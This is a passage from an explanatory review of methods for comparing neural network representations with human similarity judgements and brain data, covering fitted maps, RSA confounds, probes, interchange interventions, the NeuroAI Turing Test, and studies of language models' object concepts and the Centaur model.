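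The researcher should also check the best-fitting model against the data directly. Wilson and Collins describe data from a learner that changed its choice when the rewards changed. A model that merely repeats its earlier choices fitted these data better than one that responds to reward, even though it could never produce such a change. In the odd-one-out task, the best fitted network predicted 59.6 per cent of choices, while other people's answers predicted 67.8 per cent, so the network still misses a good deal of what people have in common.

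### Ways to restrict the fit

The simplest remedy is a smaller map. Replacing the full map with a diagonal one lowered the 20 networks' accuracy by about six percentage points on average, and removing the map lowered it by another six. A diagonal map also depends on the choice of axes. Two layers that differ only by a rotation have the same geometry, but reweighting their units individually can give them different scores.

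A penalty keeps the full map but limits how far it moves. Muttenthaler and colleagues penalised the size of $W$. A very strong penalty of this type shrinks all the similarities towards zero, so the predictions approach guessing. Avitan and Golan instead penalised the distance between $W$ and the nearest multiple of the identity matrix:

$$R(W) = \min_{\gamma}\|W - \gamma I\|_F^2$$

Here a very strong penalty returns the network to its unfitted geometry. The two penalties gave equivalent accuracy when the researchers chose the strength of each that gave the best predictive accuracy. Choosing the strength this way may favour a weaker penalty than one would want for telling networks apart.

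Avitan and Golan also suggest forbidding negative values in the fitted features, so that features can't cancel one another, and estimating a range of plausible maps instead of a single one. Each restriction is an assumption about how people use their representations, and a wrong assumption could exclude the right network.

Better stimuli can help without restricting the map. *AI-Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts* compares two sets of similarities between concepts, one based on people's descriptions alone and one that also uses AI. "Accordion" was closer to "geyser" than to "flute" in the first set, but closer to "flute" in the second. The researchers aligned the two sets to make them as similar as possible, then built 1,424 triplets on which the sets still disagreed. Thirty-one people judged all of them. If the triplets had been random, the two sets would have made the same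 prediction for many of them.

Triplets used to compare fitted networks must be ones on which the networks disagree after fitting, because the fitted map may remove a disagreement between the original networks. The work grows quickly with the number of candidates, since 20 networks form 190 pairs to separate.

### The case for fitting

An unfitted comparison still weights some units more than others. Cosines and dot products make units with larger activations count for more, but a classifier's output layer can give a small activation a large weight. A network could therefore use its features much as people do and still fail an unfitted comparison.

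People would also fail a test that required an exact match with other people. In the THINGS data, people agreed with their own earlier choices much more than with other people's. The gap may be exaggerated, because people saw the repeated triplet after only 16 to 20 others and may have remembered their answer. Still, Hebart and colleagues think models of individual participants could explain much of the remaining variation. If people share the same features but weight them differently, matching even one person with another requires some fitting.

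This suggests that the map should be flexible enough to turn one person's similarities into another's, but not much more flexible. Avitan and Golan likewise propose using differences between individuals to constrain the fit. This would be difficult with the THINGS data, which contain only about 380 choices per person on average, fewer than the parameters of a diagonal map for 512 units.

Fitted maps also appear to capture something general about human similarity judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues learned maps from THINGS choices and applied them to two other sets of photographs, which different people had arranged on a screen by similarity. The maps substantially improved the match with both sets of arrangements, so they had learned more than the peculiarities of the odd-one-out task. The improvement is weaker evidence about the underlying network, because it came from information that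 the maps had learned from people.

Whether to fit a network to human responses depends on the claim. The fitted score is the relevant one for predicting judgements about new photographs. Supporting the claim that training alone gave a network human-like similarities requires the unfitted score. Reporting both would show how much of the match came from the network and how much from the fitted map.

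### Fitting to the task instead of the choices

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) used a different type of fit to compare 86 networks with people. In one task, 91 people learned by trial and error which of two dinosaurs would like the object in each of 120 photographs. In the other, 82 people made 60 choices between two photographs, trying to collect as much reward as possible. The correct answers depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the objects were, and the rule varied between participants. No photograph appeared twice, so people had to generalise.

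For each trial, the researchers trained a linear readout on a network's activations, using only the photographs and feedback from earlier trials. The readout then made a prediction for the current trial. A second, much smaller fit estimated how strongly these predictions related to people's choices. Human choices therefore affected only a few fitted numbers, while the feedback determined the weights on the thousands of units.

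All but one of the 86 networks predicted people's choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. CLIP's very large training set does not seem to explain all of this advantage, because among networks trained on the same data, those trained with CLIP's method still predicted choices better than those trained on images alone. Demircan and colleagues caution that captions may simply add information.

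Sixteen networks in the first task and seven in the second predicted people's choices better than the features that determined the correct answers did. People were apparently using something close to those features but not identical to them.

Across networks, the results correlated only moderately with odd-one-out scores, at 0.54 for unfitted scores and 0.61 for fitted ones. The slightly higher correlation with fitted scores may be evidence for fitting, but some agreement was to be expected because the tasks shared their photographs and the researchers had taken their rules from a model of odd-one-out choices.

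Demircan and colleagues also tested networks that others had modified to be more human-like. One method, gLocal, uses THINGS choices to change a network's geometry while trying to preserve the relations between nearby images. It improved predictions of people's learning for some networks but not others, and none of the three methods they tested improved them consistently. A map that makes a network better at predicting similarity judgements doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting how people learn.

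The study compared 86 candidate networks using about 10,900 choices from the first task and 4,900 from the second. Avitan and Golan's recovery rates don't apply to it, because so little of this analysis was fitted to human choices. To defend the exact ranking, a researcher would have to simulate learners from each network and check how often the analysis ranked that network first. The advantage of CLIP training is better supported than the order of individual networks, because it was tested in a controlled comparison.

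### The analyst's choices

Besides the shape of the map, the analyst chooses which layer to use, how to compute similarity, which penalty to apply and how to divide the data. Two layers, two similarity formulas, two penalties and four shapes of map already give 32 possible analyses for each network. If the analyst reports the best-scoring one for each network, part of each score will reflect chance.

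The best layer can depend on how a network was trained. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that for classifiers with the standard training objective, the final layer always gave better unfitted scores than the second-to-last layer. For networks with other objectives, the second-to-last layer was often better. Using the same layer for every network could therefore put one group at a disadvantage, but choosing the best layer for each network adds another opportunity to fit noise. Avitan and Golan's rule was to use the last layer that held a representation rather than predictions.

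Studies calculate "zero-shot" (unfitted) scores differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues used cosines for their unfitted scores but dot products with the fitted map, so the difference between the two scores reflects the change of formula as well as the map. Avitan and Golan used dot products for both, which isolates the effect of the map.

An analyst needs three separate sets of photographs: one to fit the map, one to choose the strength of the penalty, and one to measure accuracy. If the analyst uses the same photographs to choose the penalty and to measure accuracy, the chosen penalty will be the one that happens to suit those photographs, and the accuracy score will be too high.

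A researcher can limit these problems by fixing the choices before looking at the human data and applying the same rules to every network. If several choices are equally reasonable, it is better to report results for all of them. SimCLR-L, for example, ranked near the bottom without a map and near the top with a full one, so either result alone would mislead readers about how human-like it is.

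## Adding measurements from inside the network

The adding networks A, B and C give the same response to every input, but their hidden units distinguish them. Recording activations therefore settles some questions that behaviour leaves open, but the conclusions also depend on how the researcher analyses the recordings. A score for geometric similarity can stay the same while the underlying features change, and a flexible enough analysis can give a perfect score to any algorithm the researcher proposes. Changing a network's activations gives stronger evidence than recording them, but that evidence still depends on how the researcher chooses what to change.

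### Similar geometry from different features

RSA and CKA compare the pattern of similarities inside one system with the pattern inside another. Two systems can score highly on such a comparison while responding to different features, as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) show in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In their simplest example, the stimuli are points on a plane, grouped in two clusters. One system's similarities depend on the distance between two points, and the other's on the angle between them as seen from the origin.

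| Centres of the clusters | Distance | Cosine of the angle | Match between the two geometries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 | High |
| (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 | Low |

The first two clusters differ in both position and direction, so both systems separate them. The other two lie in the same direction, so only the system that uses distance separates them clearly. Dujmović and colleagues call the high score a mimic effect and the change in score between stimulus sets a modulation effect. A mimic effect differs from mimicry in behaviour because the two systems have matching geometries despite using different features.

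They then produced the effect in image networks. They trained one network to sort small photographs into ten categories, and another on the same photographs with one pixel altered in each, at a position that indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the first network. The second network classified almost perfectly with the altered pixel and close to chance without it, so it had learned little else. On images with the altered pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. It was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the first network's geometry.

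Similarly, a network that relied on a 5-by-5-pixel patch matched recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. Choosing the pixel positions from the recordings makes a match more likely, so in a final experiment the researchers chose them using only the hierarchy of categories. They put the pixels for living things near one another and away from those for objects, with faces and bodies in separate groups. The resulting network matched the human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normal network did.

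Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't show that earlier matches between networks and brains rest on such confounds. But the final experiment supports Bowers's worry about confounds, because categories that are close in a hierarchy, such as cats and dogs, also tend to share colour, texture and shape.

The main warning sign is a score that falls sharply when the stimuli change, as it did in the image experiments when the researchers removed the pixel or patch. To control for this, researchers can repeat the comparison on several sets of images and vary the suspected features independently, as with the cow-shaped mug, which separates appearance from animacy. A match holds only for the stimuli in the comparison, even if matching geometries are matching representations. Some philosophers would say they are, because a representation gets its meaning from its relations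 to others in the same system.

### Which stimuli, and how to group them

Before calculating how similar two representations are, a researcher has to decide which inputs to include and whether to average them into groups. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much these decisions matter. They used vowels in 15 languages, because phoneticians can place each vowel on a two-dimensional chart using two resonances of the vocal tract. The chart doesn't depend on the networks being compared, so it can serve as an independent reference. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the chart with 27 representations of the same recordings.

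| Representation | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| Trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Simple spectral measurements | 0.85 |
| Untrained networks | 0.50 |
| A network trained on images | 0.33 |

The last two rows show why a raw score needs a baseline. Without one, a reader might take 0.50 as evidence of moderate learning, although the networks with that score had learned nothing.

In Khaous and Wisniewski's study, the trained models' lead over the spectral measurements was about 0.055. If two analysts each picked five English vowel categories at random, their estimates of that lead would differ by 0.146 on average. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the lead by only 0.005.

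Grouping categories and filtering vowels also changed the results. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by 0.03, so the coarser groups hid part of the difference between weak and strong representations. Polish was the only language in which the spectral measurements were ahead, and changing the minimum vowel length reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski expected to predict such shifts from which vowels the filter removed most often, but they could not, so an analyst has to rerun the comparison with different minimum lengths.

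Choosing the best layer for each model also introduced bias, because a model with many layers has many chances at a high score and a set of spectral measurements has only one. This bias accounted for 46 per cent of the reported lead. Comparing systems at the same relative depth is one way to limit it.

The choice of measure mattered less. RSA, CKA and a method that rotates one set of activations onto another ranked the 27 representations in almost the same order. The three rankings agreed less without the untrained and image networks, which are easy to tell from the rest. A more basic problem with CKA is that Davari and colleagues, cited by Khaous and Wisniewski, could drive it to arbitrary values while hardly changing what a network computes.

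The choice of categories affected the rankings of models less than the sizes of the differences between them. The rankings from two random sets of 14 categories correlated at 0.93, but those from sets of five correlated at only 0.54. These results come only from English, and other domains may behave differently. Still, a study of the THINGS photographs involves similar decisions, such as which objects to include and whether to average all the tools. Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing the categories one by one, because no summary statistic they tried could replace the list.

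### Simple features take up more of the activity

Even with well-chosen stimuli, the geometry of a network's representations can barely reflect a feature that the network has learned perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two yes-or-no features of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network reported both without error on new inputs, but the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one about 5 per cent.

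Because of this imbalance, if each feature splits the stimuli evenly, the squared distance between the average activations for "yes" and "no" is about ten times as large for the easy feature as for the hard one. A plot of the first principal components shows clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone looking only at the plot would conclude that the network had learned one feature, although its behaviour shows that it had learned both.

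The same imbalance distorts RSA. Networks that had learned both features looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained on the same set of hard features also resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy features. Two systems can therefore score high because of the simple part of what they compute, or score low even though they do the same job.

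Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons why simple features take up more of a network's activity than hard ones. The first is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the activity. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map can turn into one another. To compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", one network might have a unit for each of the two cases, while another might have units for "at least one" and "both". No linear map converts between them because the first network's units respond the same way when neither input is on as when both are, while the second's respond the same way whichever single input is on.

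Changing the similarity measure doesn't solve the problem, because the bias persisted with cosine similarity and giving every direction equal weight would amplify noise. The better control is to list everything the system can do and look for the internal basis of each ability, including those that barely show in the geometry. This is feasible for a network with two outputs but much harder for a person.

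The basis may not be easy to find. Lampinen and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. The calculation is systematic, but each intermediate state looks meaningless to anyone without the key. The method is too slow for many practical uses, so brains and ordinary networks are unlikely to work this way. Still, it shows that a system need not store the information it uses in an easily readable form.

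### What a probe can find

Probes like Mutlu's are trained to predict one named property, so they can detect a feature that accounts for little of the layer's activity. High accuracy on new stimuli means the layer carries information about the property in a form this type of classifier can use. For example, a linear probe on network A could recover $x_1 - x_2$ exactly by dividing the first hidden unit's value by three and subtracting the second's.

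A powerful probe may learn to make a distinction that the network itself has not made. Suppose the "activations" are just the pixels of a photograph and the probe is a large vision network. The probe will learn to recognise animals, even in new photographs, although nothing has separated animals from objects before the probe receives the pixels. The same probe could therefore succeed on a hidden layer even if the network had not separated them by that layer.

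John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for one version of this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a language model. In the control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The figures below are invented.

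| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Large | 97% | 93% | 4 points |

The large probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have reached nearly the same score by memorising words. The linear probe is better evidence that the layer organises words by part of speech.

Control tasks measure how easily a probe memorises. They are less suited to detecting a probe that computes a systematic property itself, like the vision network reading pixels. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on the trained network, training has added little to its accuracy.

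Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) report in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be. Some plot accuracy against the probe's complexity, while others measure how briefly the labels can be described given the activations, which penalises probes that need many examples. Mutlu's comparison of probes trained on 50 and 500 examples follows similar reasoning. Linear probes are common, but they assume that the network encodes the property linearly, and some properties appear not to be encoded that way.

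Even an ideal probe would show only that information is present. Network A carries the difference between its inputs, but its output doesn't depend on that difference.

### Changing the internal state

An intervention tests for functionality, that is, whether a network uses a piece of information. The researcher changes part of the hidden state, runs the rest of the network as usual, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The table shows two interventions on network A, starting from the input (1, 1).

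| Change to the hidden units | Hidden units | Difference according to the probe | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (3, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Add (3, −1) | (6, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Add (3, 1) | (6, 2) | 0 | 4 |

The first intervention changes the probe's reading but not the output, while the second changes the output but not the probe's reading. So the network uses the sum but not the difference, even though a probe can read both perfectly.

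Researchers can test a whole algorithm in the same way. One task in the paper by Sutter and colleagues presents two pairs of items. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A plausible algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two decisions. The test of that algorithm, called an interchange intervention, goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as AA BB. Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes".
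2. Run it on a second input, such as AC BB, in which the first pair doesn't match.
3. Copy the part of the second hidden state that supposedly encodes "the first pair matches" into the run on the base input.
4. Check the output. The algorithm now has one pair that matches and one that doesn't, so it predicts "no".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the predicted answer. The main difficulty is knowing which part of the hidden state to copy, because networks often spread a variable over many units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the hidden state into new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. They train the map so that swapping those coordinates produces the answers the algorithm predicts, and then measure accuracy on new swaps.

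Training the map can create the alignment it is supposed to detect. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under a few assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. In every layer, different inputs must produce different hidden states, and every output must be reachable from some hidden state. The network also needs enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

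The idea behind the proof resembles Anderson's translation between codes. Because no two inputs share a hidden state, a map can recover the input and every intermediate value in the algorithm from that state. After a swap, the map only has to convert the new combination into some hidden state that leads to the predicted answer. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

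In practice, Sutter and colleagues learned maps that worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. On the task with two pairs, a flexible map reached over 80 per cent accuracy with an untrained network. In another task, a language model has to complete a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". Untrained language models can't do this, but with a flexible map the swaps gave the predicted name almost every time, so the map must have supplied much of the skill.

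With a linear map, the variables for the two pairs were much harder to manipulate in the third layer of the trained network than in earlier layers, but with a more flexible, nonlinear map, manipulation worked almost equally well in all layers. A claim about where a network stores a variable can therefore depend on which map the researcher allows.

The general proof does not apply when the map is restricted to rotations, and the results looked more sensible. For a language model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. But a linear map sometimes did better than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task. Using a linear map also means assuming something about how the network encodes information. Sutter and colleagues know of no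 principled way to choose which kind of map to use, and advise deciding case by case.

Two controls are easy to add. The first is to train the same map on an untrained copy of the network, since high accuracy there means that the method can succeed without any learned algorithm. The second is to test the map on material that differs more from the training examples. The maps for the name task worked on new sentences but failed on names that were not in the training sentences, which suggests that they depended on particular names rather than on sentence structure.

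A successful intervention confirms one cause of the behaviour but may also miss others, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, and better maps won't remove this limit. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on using principal components, regression or clustering, which favour the simple features that dominate the activity. A strong intervention can even hide the effect of a second mechanism that normally contributes, making the first look like the only cause.

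### Whether two networks share an explanation

To explain a network's behaviour as an algorithm, researchers often start by finding the circuit, the subset of parts that drives that behaviour. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Two teams might therefore describe the same network differently without either making a mistake.

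Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to compare networks without first describing their algorithms. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they generate variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Their score, congruity, is 1 if neither is closer on average and 0 if the network's own variants are always closer.

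Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written algorithms sort the list and check it, and two others count. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy could hardly distinguish them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, which suggests that congruity also reflects partial similarity.

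On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, pairs of language models with one from the GPT-2 family and one from the Pythia family had an average score of 0.13. Within the two families, the averages were 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier studies that examined the models by hand and found different circuits in the two families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

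The result is encouraging because the method recovers known differences between networks that behave alike. However, the method needs a reliable list of the parts that don't matter, and for GPT-2 and Pythia that list came from the earlier studies. It also uses linear maps to compare activations, so it may miss a hard feature that accounts for little of the activity.

If an explanation specifies only a network's outputs, every network with those outputs implements it, so they all count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations guarantee similar explanations only to the extent that the explanations are detailed enough to exclude most networks with the same outputs.

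### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Researchers can't generate variants of a person's brain, and they can rarely change its activity. For comparisons with brains, Feather and colleagues propose what they call the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if both its behaviour and its internal activity differ from an individual's by no more than individuals differ from one another. The procedure is the same for behaviour and for brain recordings:

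1. Choose a measure of distance, and calculate it between every pair of individuals on the same stimuli.
2. Calculate the same distance between the model and each individual.
3. Use a statistical test to compare the two sets of distances. The model passes if the test finds no difference and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

There are two arguments for the test: behaviour alone cannot establish what happens inside a network, and researchers have lacked an agreed standard of success. They often compare a model with a ceiling based on repeated recordings from the same individual, which another individual's brain would also fail to reach. Some models do much better when the standard is how well one animal's brain predicts another's. In a standard set of recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, models predict the activity about 90 per cent as well as another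 macaque's brain does. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex, the best models fall far short. Researchers can use this comparison to identify where they need harder experiments and where they need better models.

One objection is that the test may be too easy to pass, because finding no difference is weak evidence when there are few individuals. If the measure is symmetric, three animals give three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. A two-sided rank test on these values can't give a p-value below 0.1, so it would never detect a difference at the usual 0.05 level. The decision would then depend only on whether the model's distances looked larger. The macaque recordings that Dujmović and colleagues used came from only two animals. Feather and colleagues accept that poor data can make the test lenient, and recommend checking whether agreement between animals keeps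 rising as researchers add neurons and stimuli.

Lampinen and colleagues raise a more basic problem with using differences between individuals as the standard. Two individuals may compute the same hard feature in ways that don't map onto each other. A model that captures only the simple features they share could then match each of them as well as they match one another. In their simulations, networks trained on easy features resembled networks trained on hard features more than the hard-feature networks resembled one another. Feather and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation for a model that beats the standard. It may resemble an average brain more than any single brain does. The requirement to match behaviour would rule out the networks trained on easy features, because they couldn't do the hard tasks.

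A behavioural test would also reveal that the network relied on a patch, if the test included images without one. If every image had a patch, the network could name the objects and match the macaque recordings. Feather and colleagues recommend repeated rounds with new stimuli and several measures, as do Dujmović and colleagues. But Feather and colleagues disagree with some claims about confounds. They argue that the inferior temporal cortex encodes more than an object's category, so a good model should too, in response to the criticism that models predict this region by processing backgrounds.

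Others worry that a benchmark stops being useful once researchers aim for a high score. Feather and colleagues answer that their test isn't tied to any one measure, and that scores have often levelled off or fallen. But because the test allows different measures, the analyst has one more choice to make, and a claim that a model has passed means little without details of the measure, the stimuli and the number of individuals.

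Some critics prefer an explanation that people can understand to an accurate prediction. Feather and colleagues see no conflict between the two, because a network that predicts the brain well is much easier to analyse than the brain. This is a reasonable research plan, but researchers would still have to find the explanation after a network passed the test.

Many comparisons with people cannot yet include the internal half of the test, because no one has recorded the participants' brains. Even the behavioural half requires different people to answer the same questions, so a researcher using the THINGS data could use only the small set of triplets that many people judged.

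## Claims that language models share human concepts

Outside researchers can rarely record the activations of commercial language models, so behaviour is often the only evidence they have about these networks. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore gave such models the odd-one-out task that Hebart and colleagues had given people. They conclude that the models' representations of objects share fundamental similarities with people's but are not identical to them.

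### Sixty-six dimensions from a model's choices

Du and colleagues tested two models on the same 4.7 million triplets of THINGS objects that people had judged. ChatGPT-3.5 accepted only text, so they gave it each object's name and a short definition. They gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs.

They then fitted an embedding (a list of numbers for each object) to each model's choices. The method uses the same softmax formula as the fitted linear maps, but it adjusts the objects' numbers directly instead of reweighting activations. The numbers can't be negative, and a penalty pushes most of them towards zero, which makes the dimensions easier to name. Two of the dimensions were labelled "animal-related" and "food-related".

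The method never uses activations, so it would produce dimensions from any consistent source of choices, even a printed table of answers. The embedding therefore summarises what a model chose, on the assumption that it chose by comparing dot products, and does not measure the model's hidden states.

Du and colleagues tested how well each embedding predicted further choices from the same source. They estimated each ceiling from repeated judgements of the same triplets. The last column is calculated from their figures.

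| Source of the choices | Accuracy of the embedding | Ceiling | Share of the range from guessing to the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% | 74% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 91% |

Du and colleagues report higher shares (87, 86 and 95 per cent) because they divide accuracy by the ceiling. On that scale, guessing scores about 50 per cent. On either scale, the embedding is a less complete summary of the models' choices than of people's, and none of these figures is a comparison between a model and people.

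The researchers compared the models with people by matching their dimensions. Of ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, 31 had a correlation above 0.4 with some human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. That standard is lenient, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16 per cent of their variance. Predictions levelled off at about 60 dimensions for all three sources, and the researchers chose 66 to match the human embedding. They also refitted the embedding from 20 random starts and recovered most of the dimensions, so the fit is stable, but this doesn't show that the models use those dimensions.

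Dimensions for red, black and tubular things appeared only in the human data. For ChatGPT-3.5, this may be partly because it was given definitions of the objects, which seldom include the colour of the one in the photograph. The text model came closer to people when it was given descriptions of the individual photographs. But the input is probably not the whole explanation. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, without showing the people photographs. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini recovered the features that have little to do with the senses or movement, but not the sensory and motor ones.

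### Choices compared with activations

Du and colleagues compared the choices of two open models with the models' activations. For each model, they made one table of similarities between 48 objects from its choices and another from the cosines between its activations.

| Model | Answers with activations | Answers with people | Activations with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters, text only) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
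| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters, text and images) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

These correlations mean that the similarities in Llama's answers shared about 30 per cent of their variance with the similarities in its activations. For Qwen2-VL, the figure was 14 per cent. Du and colleagues take the results as support for studying closed models through their choices. The results support using choices to compare a model's judgements with people's, but they are weak evidence that the choices reflect the activations, especially in Qwen2-VL, whose answers were far more human-like than its activations.

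However, the researchers' choice of activations may have lowered both correlations. For Qwen2-VL, they used activations from the part that processes images, before the language part that produces the answer. For Llama, they averaged the last layer's activations over all the words in a description. Activations from another layer might match the answers better, and interventions could show which layers the answers depend on.

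A second question is whether the choices reflect one stable set of similarities. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three tasks: listing an object's features, judging triplets and rating pairs. Similarities from language-model triplet choices closely matched the human ones, explaining 80 per cent of the variance in those from human triplet choices and 82 per cent in those from human feature lists. But the different tasks gave a coherent structure only in people, not in the models, which were GPT-3 and versions of Flan. For example, Flan-XXL's pair ratings did not reliably separate living from non-living things.

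If a model's answers all came from a single geometry, the three tasks should have agreed much better. Du and colleagues used only triplets, so their dimensions may just describe how a model answers triplet questions. Repeating the study with pair ratings would help test this, and it is feasible with somewhat newer models. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* collected such ratings from GPT-4-Vision, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for photographs of 55 kinds of object. Du and colleagues also tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 2,171 triplets and still found notable differences from people. All these models are several generations old by late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would answer.

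### The comparison with brain data

Du and colleagues also report that their embeddings align strongly with brain activity. They used functional MRI recordings from four people who had looked at photographs of natural scenes. The models had never judged these scenes, so the researchers had to estimate where each scene would fall on the 66 dimensions.

They did this with CLIP, a different network. First they trained a regression to predict the 66 dimensions of the THINGS objects from CLIP's activations. Then they applied it to the scenes:

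$$\hat D = CB$$

Here $C$ holds CLIP's activations, with a row for each scene, $B$ is the fitted matrix, and $\hat D$ holds the estimated dimensions (leaving out a constant for each dimension). $B$ is another fitted linear map, but its target is an embedding of a model's choices. The choices of ChatGPT-3.5 or Gemini affect only $B$, and no activation from either model enters the comparison with the brain.

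When the researchers compared geometries, ChatGPT-3.5's embedding matched the brain about 60 per cent as well as the human embedding did, and Gemini's about 85 per cent as well. When they instead fitted a regression to each small volume of brain tissue, the figures rose to 90 per cent and nearly 100 per cent, so more fitting narrowed the gap, as it had with the odd-one-out scores.

In brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, Gemini's embedding did better than one made from CLIP, so Gemini's choices had added information about which of CLIP's features matter there. This result describes Gemini's choices, not its hidden states. One could test whether a language model's hidden states resemble brain activity by comparing the activations of an open model such as Qwen2-VL directly with the same recordings.

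### Centaur's predictions

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained an open language model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on human choices and called the result Centaur. The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and the text gives the instructions and then lists every key a participant pressed and every reward. The data also include the odd-one-out task, with words in place of photographs.

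Binz and colleagues left Llama's weights unchanged and added small trainable matrices throughout the network. The matrices have only 0.15 per cent as many parameters as the original model, but that is still about 100 million. Training adjusted them to make the participants' choices more probable. Because the matrices are in every layer, training on human choices could change all of the model's internal processing, whereas a fitted linear map only reweights one layer's output.

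The main score is the negative log of the probability that a model gave to the participant's actual choice, averaged over choices, so a lower score is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Cognitive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options, after training without any three-option version | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
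| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared. Versions of Llama tuned for other purposes, such as following instructions, did no better than the original, so Centaur's advantage over Llama came from the human data.

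The comparison favours Centaur, though. Binz and colleagues used one set of parameters for all participants in each cognitive model, while Centaur had the participant's earlier choices in its input and could adapt to a cautious or an impulsive person. For the new experiments, the cognitive models also kept the parameters from the most similar training experiment, which may be why one of them did badly when there were three options.

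Results from Binz and colleagues illustrate why accurate prediction is weak evidence about mechanism. In one experiment, people chose between two products on the basis of four expert ratings. The researchers used Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters, to find choices that a simpler model had missed. They then wrote a one-line formula that averages two rules of thumb. One rule counts the positive ratings, and the other gives most weight to the best expert. With two numbers fitted to each person, the formula predicted the choices about as well as Centaur, scoring 71.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters (lower is better).

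### What the critics changed

Critics dispute what Centaur's success means for theories of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) interprets Binz and colleagues as treating accurate prediction as a sign that the model's processes are aligned with human ones. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes Psych-101 as a resource for training and testing language models but objects, as its title indicates, that Centaur does not provide a theory. Binz and colleagues themselves describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step.

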